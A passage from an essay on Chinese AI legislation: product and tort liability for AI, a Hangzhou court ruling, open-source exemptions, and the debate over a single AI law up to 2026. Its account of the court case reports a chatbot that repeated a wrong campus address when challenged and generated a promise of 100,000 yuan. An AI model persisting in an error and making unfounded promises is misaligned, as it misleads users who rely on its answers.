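Zheng also argues that a product need not be tangible. Information that an AI system produces could count as a product, and courts would have to distinguish products from services by type. To decide whether a product is unreasonably dangerous, Zheng would consider its instructions, the influence of other products, its ability to learn and its updates. He also wants technical standards to reflect the new safety needs of AI.

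On causation, Zheng distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that replaces one. If a program suggests the wrong dose and a doctor prescribes it, a court has to decide whether the doctor's decision breaks the chain of causation between the program's error and the patient's injury. When a robot travels alone, there may be no such decision, but its maker could argue that the robot's learned behaviour was the real cause. Zheng wants courts to consider both kinds of intervening cause, and would add a presumption of causation. The presumption would help a pedestrian hit by a robot with a known defect if the only question was whether the defect caused the collision, but it would not establish that the robot was defective.

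Two existing defences also fit AI badly. Under the Product Quality Law, a maker is not liable if the defect did not exist when the product entered circulation, or if the science of the time could not have detected it (the development-risk defence). If the maker sells the robot in January and installs a faulty update in June, the defect did not exist in January, but it would be absurd to excuse the maker for a defect it introduced. Zheng says the defence for later defects has to take account of updates and self-learning.

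Zheng would limit the development-risk defence by distinguishing between levels of risk and requiring makers to keep monitoring their products. This seems right for software, because a maker can often learn from machines in use and correct a fault it could not have found before the sale.

The Hangzhou Internet Court has since ruled on whether AI output is a product. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot app about university admissions and received an incorrect campus address. When the user objected, the app repeated the error and generated a promise of 100,000 yuan if the answer was wrong, according to Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG. The user sued. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed.

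The court did not treat the promise as legally binding, partly because AI has no legal personality under Chinese law, as CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* explains. The news outlet Sixth Tone reports that the court classified the content as a service, so the user had to prove the developer's fault and actual harm. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* gives the reasoning in what appears to be the same case. The judges found that generative AI has no specific purpose and that nobody could practically test it against a quality standard. They also thought the content did not normally pose a high risk and that the provider could not properly foresee or control it.

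The result matches Zheng's fault rule for low-risk AI. The reasoning is also compatible with his broader idea of a product, since none of these reasons depends on whether the output is tangible. A program that only reads chest X-rays has a specific purpose, and one can test it against scans with known diagnoses.

### Open source

In the article on product liability, Zheng sees no need for a separate open-source defence. Article 90 of the draft shields providers of open-source foundation models from joint liability. The two positions are compatible because Zheng is writing about producers whose own products are defective, while Article 90 deals with whether a model's provider is liable for illegal things other people do with it.

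If the robot's vision system relied on an open-source model and the robot's maker deliberately used the robot to film people in their homes, Article 90 would protect the model's provider from joint liability. Article 90 would not prevent a pedestrian from suing the robot's maker over a vision system that fails to recognise people in the rain.

Article 95's exclusion of free open-source AI is harder to reconcile with Zheng's view if it removes such AI from the whole statute, although even then it would not repeal the product liability rules in other laws. Article 90 is also generous, since it protects providers that know about the illegal use and providers that make money from their open-source models. Wu would exempt only non-commercial, fully open-source systems, and accepts that openness may increase misuse.

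### Xu Rongling's objection

Xu Rongling, of the Internet Governance Institute in Hangzhou, rejects the idea behind schemes like Zheng's in *人工智能侵权立法中的归责逻辑冲突与矫正* (2025). Xu argues that tort law should base liability on differences between the interests it protects, and that the EU's risk grades belong to administrative law, where regulators decide which systems to supervise. In Xu's view, using the grades to decide who compensates whom confuses the two branches of law and leaves the parties uncertain about their liability.

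Xu also doubts that private lawsuits can control the risks of AI well, because the harm may be severe, those responsible may avoid being sued, and information is expensive to obtain. Xu would use "public interest" to divide the work between administrative law and tort law, and add a general clause letting tort law cover new risks in limited cases.

Zheng's article came out before Xu's objection, but it contains the material for a reply. Zheng says that applying different standards to different types of risk fits the general principles of tort law. The Civil Code already does this by imposing no-fault liability for nuclear facilities and civil aircraft because of the danger involved. Xu therefore cannot object to the principle of grading liability by danger.

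The fair sharing of risk is the most persuasive of Zheng's three reasons for no-fault liability. The delivery company chose to put the robot on the pavement and profits from it, while the pedestrian did neither. The company can also spread the cost over its customers. The need for compensation would justify no-fault liability for low-risk machines too, since a pedestrian hit by one needs the money just as badly. Avoiding conflicts within the liability system is a good reason to treat a dangerous service like a dangerous product, but it does not show that risk grades should decide which services are dangerous. Zheng also argues that graded liability carries out graded regulation, but this assumes that tort law should follow the regulator's grades, which Xu disputes.

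Xu's objection is strongest when liability depends on a regulator's list. Authorities may classify AI as critical because it supports important infrastructure or because a model is very large, but neither fact makes it as dangerous to bystanders as an aircraft. If they added the delivery robot to the list in June, the burden of proof for a collision in July would change even though the robot had not. Wu similarly argues that the label "high-risk" cannot by itself justify strict liability.

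Xu's dividing line has problems too, because a robot on a crowded pavement can both endanger public safety and break one person's leg. In *人工智能风险的法律规制* (2024), Ding Xiaodong, a law professor at Renmin University, would use tort law to regulate companies after the fact and prefers to assess risk by industry and context. Zheng could accept much of this without giving up no-fault liability. The legislature could impose no-fault liability on named uses, such as robots on public pavements, through the application statutes that Zheng already recommends, and the regulator's list would then no longer determine who pays.

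## The dispute over a single AI law and the official plans up to December 2026

The stricter liability rules that Zheng proposes need a statute, and in 2024 he thought one was coming. The State Council included an AI Law in its lists of bills in preparation for 2023 and 2024, but has not listed one since. Officials still promise AI legislation, and scholars disagree about whether it should be a single law.

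### The plans since 2023

The State Council publishes an annual plan listing the bills it means to submit, and the Standing Committee of the legislature publishes one listing the bills it expects to review. The Standing Committee also adopts a plan for its five-year term. The current one came out in September 2023, three months after the State Council had announced the AI Law, and Xu and Zhang point out that the plan does not mention such a law.

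| Year | State Council | Standing Committee |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI Law among the bills in preparation | AI on the agenda |
| 2025 | No AI bill listed | Projects on the "healthy development" of AI, for research and drafting |
| 2026 | No AI bill listed, but a promise of "comprehensive legislation" | Same wording on AI as in 2025 |

The Standing Committee released its plan on 8 May 2024 (NPC Observer, 2024), and AI was among its subjects, according to Trivium China's *Tech is not above the law* (2024). The State Council published its own 2024 plan the same month. In July, Wang Hongyu, director of the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, gave a keynote speech on the AI Law at a conference in Beijing (Geopolitechs, 2024).

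The AI Law then disappeared from the State Council's list. In *《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2025), the State Council named 16 bills that it intended to submit and 25 more that it was preparing. These included bills on blood donation and flood control, but none on AI. The document does not explain the omission.

The Standing Committee's 2025 plan includes AI among its preparatory items. These begin with 22 named laws, followed by "legislative projects" on broader subjects: the fiscal and tax system, online offences and the healthy development of AI (人工智能健康发展). The Standing Committee asked "the parties concerned" to speed up research and drafting, and would schedule a review if circumstances allowed. Its 2026 plan keeps this wording for AI, and none of the 34 bills it lists for review is an AI law.

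A project on the healthy development of AI could be one law, several laws or a set of amendments. Zheng warned in 2024 against confusing an AI Law with AI legislation in general. By 2025 the official plans had dropped the narrower term and kept the broader one. He had read the 2023 plan as a sign that a unified law was about to emerge, which was at least premature.

An AI bill could still reach the Standing Committee without appearing on the lists. The 2026 plan allows for unlisted laws that carry out the Party leadership's decisions in certain fields, which include "new quality productive forces", the official term for advanced, technology-driven industry. The same clause in the 2025 plan did not mention this field.

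In March 2026 the Standing Committee's work report promised to strengthen research on AI legislation. Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, told Global Times that AI legislation was a global problem and that China had to balance regulating AI with safeguarding it. Also in March, the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI legislation, as Xinhua reported in *Minister: China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). Vice-minister Wu Zeng told a press conference in May that the ministry would speed up work on "comprehensive legislation" for AI, according to the Chinese site of Global Times.

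Neither the plans nor these statements mention a finished official draft, and none appears to be public. If a bill reached the Standing Committee in January 2027, NPC Observer's usual range of six to fourteen months would put its adoption between July 2027 and March 2028.

### What "comprehensive legislation" could mean

In the preface to its 2026 legislative work plan, released on 11 May, the State Council promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence" and to improve legislation on AI's common elements and rules for its key uses. China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) translates the preface.

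This closely resembles the structure Zheng recommended in 2024, which combined a general law, laws on the elements and application statutes. There is no evidence that the State Council took it from Zheng or from the scholars' draft. Other scholars had proposed similar structures, and a government that already regulates data, algorithms and driverless cars separately could easily arrive at this one independently.

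The State Council's list of elements is longer than Zheng's, adding intellectual property, network security and supply chain security to data, computing power and algorithms. Han objected in 2024 that the list of elements was unstable, and the plan supports his objection. Training data goes into making a model in a way that network security does not. The longer list is harmless as a work programme for ministries, but a statute could hardly define its subject this way.

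"Comprehensive legislation" (综合性立法) probably means a single national law. Xu and Zhang use the term for rules common to all uses of AI, which the central legislature would enact, and the State Council mentions it separately from the rules on elements and uses. It is still odd that the State Council did not list the law. The State Council named 28 bills in preparation for 2026, including a telecommunications law and an aerospace law, so it could have listed an AI law even at an early stage of drafting.

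Meanwhile, the legislature has started to add AI provisions to existing laws. It revised the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the new version took effect on 1 January 2026. Cao (2026), in *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*, reports that the revised law supports basic AI research, improves ethics rules and strengthens risk monitoring and safety oversight. In late 2025, the Cyberspace Administration also published draft rules on AI services that interact with people in a humanlike way.

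Two other bills in the State Council's 2026 plan matter for Zheng's proposals. One would amend the Product Quality Law, and Zheng wanted the state to start drafting the AI Law during that revision so that the two would fit together. The amendment is now among the bills in preparation, but the AI Law is not. The amendment's drafters may therefore have to decide how product liability treats software updates before anyone knows what the AI Law will require of the companies that issue them. The other bill, which the State Council intends to submit in 2026, would amend the Road Traffic Safety Law. It would be an obvious place to settle who pays for crashes with driverless cars, though the plan does not indicate whether it will.

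### The case for waiting

Zhou Hanhua's *论我国人工智能立法的定位* (2024) makes the best-known argument for working through existing laws. Zhou works at the Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, as does Zhou Hui, who led the Model Law, but their positions differ considerably. Zhou Hanhua sees two approaches in Chinese rules on AI, one that treats it as information content to manage and another that treats it as a technology and industry to develop. He thinks the content approach leads to mismatches. This is understandable, because a regulator mainly concerned with what chatbots tell the public has few useful questions to ask about a model that designs alloys.

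Zhou would treat AI as advanced technology, state the basic principles of safety and development, and then change the law branch by branch, both repealing rules that hold AI back and adding new ones. He wants small, quick steps because a one-size-fits-all statute could do damage that is hard to reverse.

The Ministry of Justice already describes some of its lawmaking in similar terms. At the May press conference, Wu Zeng praised "small, quick and agile" legislation (小快灵) and then announced the work on comprehensive AI legislation, so the ministry evidently thinks it can do both.

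Zhou's point about reversibility is less decisive than it looks, because the legislature can amend an AI law like any other, and ten small amendments in ten statutes may be harder to undo than one bad chapter. But small steps do limit the damage from each mistake, which matters when nobody can predict which rules will turn out badly.

Mei Xiaying (2025), in *人工智能立法的基本问题*, comes to a similar conclusion from legal theory. Mei, a law professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, argues that the time for a unified law is "not yet fully mature" and gives three reasons:

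- lawmakers have not completed the change in thinking that AI requires;
- law can respond to technology only to a limited extent, and late;
- a unified law for a new field has to be both novel and systematic.

The third and most demanding reason is that Mei would base the law on two new objects of regulation, deep-learning algorithms and the relationship between humans and machines, and neither is ready. Mei finds that current ideas of transparency, accountability and explainability do not form a coherent theory, and that the solution ultimately depends on opening the algorithmic "black box". The relationship between humans and machines is still changing, though Mei already proposes that humans should lead it, that the law should not treat machines as people and that safety should be a principle.

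This is a very demanding standard. Regulators approve some medicines without knowing exactly how they work, because trials can show whether they are safe enough. A legislature could likewise require tests of a diagnostic system and make someone liable for its errors, even if its inner workings remained obscure. If China waits for researchers to explain how AI systems work, it may wait a long time, and people will be using the systems in the meantime.

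Ding Xiaodong takes a middle position. According to Xu and Zhang, Ding would first legislate for particular fields and uses, to meet practical needs, and consider a unified law later, the reverse of Zheng's order. Ding's approach lets lawmakers learn from real cases before they generalise, but the early statutes may define the same roles differently.

Xu and Zhang also explain why the EU's example is a weak argument for a single Chinese law, although they favour a general law. The EU wanted to stop its 27 member states from splitting the market with different rules, and negotiating a separate law for each sector would have taken a great deal of effort. China has one national legislature and can respond to new uses more quickly, but its regulation is fragmented between ministries. Xu and Zhang name five bodies that share responsibility for AI, including the market regulator, the Cyberspace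 Administration and the police ministry, and warn that these bodies may compete for some tasks and avoid others.

### The case for one law

Zhang Linghan argued for one law under her own name in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024). She wants a law in the style of general provisions (总则式), like the opening part of a civil code, which sets out rules for the specific parts to build on. She says it should promote development, put people at its centre and leave room for uncertainty, and that lawmakers should complete the system step by step. Another of her reasons for the law is that countries are competing over AI rules as well as AI technology, and she wants it to serve both international cooperation and competition.

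This is close to Zheng's position. Under both, lawmakers would pass a general law early and leave much of the detail for later. Defending either position therefore requires showing that the general law is worth having on its own, but not that lawmakers already know what the detail should be.

Wang Yi, an associate professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that piecemeal rules overlap, define the same terms differently and contradict one another. As a result, companies cannot plan, the public does not know its rights and officials can enforce selectively. A dedicated law, in Wang's view, would give everyone the same definitions and standards.

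Wang's larger argument is that trust supports safety, efficiency and innovation alike. Scholars have mostly debated how to weigh these three goals, which Wang thinks is unproductive because the weights change with the technology and its use. A hospital that trusts the rules on data will share scans, which improves the models. Patients will be more willing to use an AI diagnosis if they know they can challenge it, and companies that expect stable rules will invest.

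Wang shows that trust is useful, but not that a single statute is the best way to produce it. A good product liability rule in the Product Quality Law would also make people more willing to trust a robot. Trust is also an awkward purpose for a law, because people can trust a fluent chatbot that does not deserve it. Wang partly avoids this problem by tying trust to tests of algorithms, data, responsible parties and oversight, though these tests then matter more than trust itself.

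Wang also uses Zheng's term 留白 (leaving blank), but for a different purpose. Zheng would leave out questions on which people do not yet agree, while Wang would set minimum requirements on data security, explanation and liability, prohibit discrimination and misuse, and otherwise leave developers free. Wang's minimum is fairly demanding, since it comes with mandatory filing for high-risk algorithms, outside checks for bias, credit records for companies and a specialised arbitration body. If Mei is right that explainability is not yet a coherent idea, the requirement on explanation is premature.

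Practitioners are divided too. Zhang Yi, a national political adviser who has submitted AI proposals three years in a row, told Cao that scattered rules lack coordinated oversight and that liability and ethics need a unified law. Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, thinks it unrealistic to seek perfect rules so early and expects court rulings to provide a basis for later legislation. In the Party's legal newspaper, *Legal Daily*, Shi Jianzhong, a vice-president of China University of Political Science and Law, called for progress on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025).

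### What a law with gaps would add

Zheng accepts much of what the sceptics say. Mei concludes from similar premises that China should wait, but Zheng argues for passing a law that lacks detail and has gaps.

The gaps are a good answer to the worry that a law would fix disputed rules too early, since it cannot wrongly settle questions it leaves out. Zheng's clauses deferring to other laws also help, because they make a bad general rule easier to replace.

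Each gap, however, leaves the law with less to do. Suppose a bank's AI system rejects a woman's loan application. The scholars' draft would let her demand an explanation and reject a decision made by AI alone, but the Personal Information Protection Law already gives her very similar rights. General principles on ethics and safety would also add less than in 2024, because the Cybersecurity Law now covers both. A thin AI law made up of such provisions would mostly repeat laws already in force.

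Coordination between regulators is a more promising subject for a general law. Xu and Zhang want a national authority to oversee AI while sector regulators write the detailed rules. A general law could create that authority and give it powers over products as well as online services, without settling on a theory of AI. The State Council could probably do some of this itself by redistributing work among its ministries, but it could not create new individual rights or new grounds for civil liability that way.

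A statute would make the most difference to liability, because ministries cannot replace the ordinary fault rule with presumed fault or no-fault liability. Amending the Product Quality Law would help people injured by a defective machine, but it would not obviously help a patient misled by an online diagnostic service. Zheng designed application liability to cover both. Liability is therefore the strongest argument for his version of the law, but scholars disagree sharply about it, so a drafter who omitted every disputed question would leave it out. Zheng's proposals make more sense if the law settles liability despite the disagreement and lets application statutes depart from the general rule.

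A law can leave data ownership for later, but it has to define AI and the people it binds by the day it takes effect. It may be unclear who counts as the developer, provider or user of a travel-booking agent when one company built it, another supplies its model, a travel site offers it to the public and a customer tells it what to do. If the AI Law defines these roles wrongly, every application statute that borrows the definitions will repeat the mistake. The objection that a law is premature therefore still has force against Zheng on the basic categories, which Zheng concedes are unsettled.

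China has started with a short, general law before. The 1986 General Principles of the Civil Law had only 156 articles. Separate laws on contracts, property and torts followed over more than two decades, and the legislature combined these laws in the Civil Code in 2020. This supports Zheng's approach, since a law with little detail proved useful long before the detailed rules were ready. But courts in 1986 had few other civil statutes to rely on. An AI Law would join existing laws on data, cybersecurity and product quality, so it would have to add more to be worth passing.

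It is unclear whether Zheng would still legislate in the same order. His most recent known statement on this is the 2024 essay, published while the State Council still listed an AI Law by name. His 2025 article on users is about their duties and liability. If the Road Traffic Safety Law and the Product Quality Law change first, the AI Law would come after some of the special rules it was meant to guide. Its drafters could then generalise from existing rules, as Ding prefers, but would also have to fit their definitions around choices other ministries had already made.
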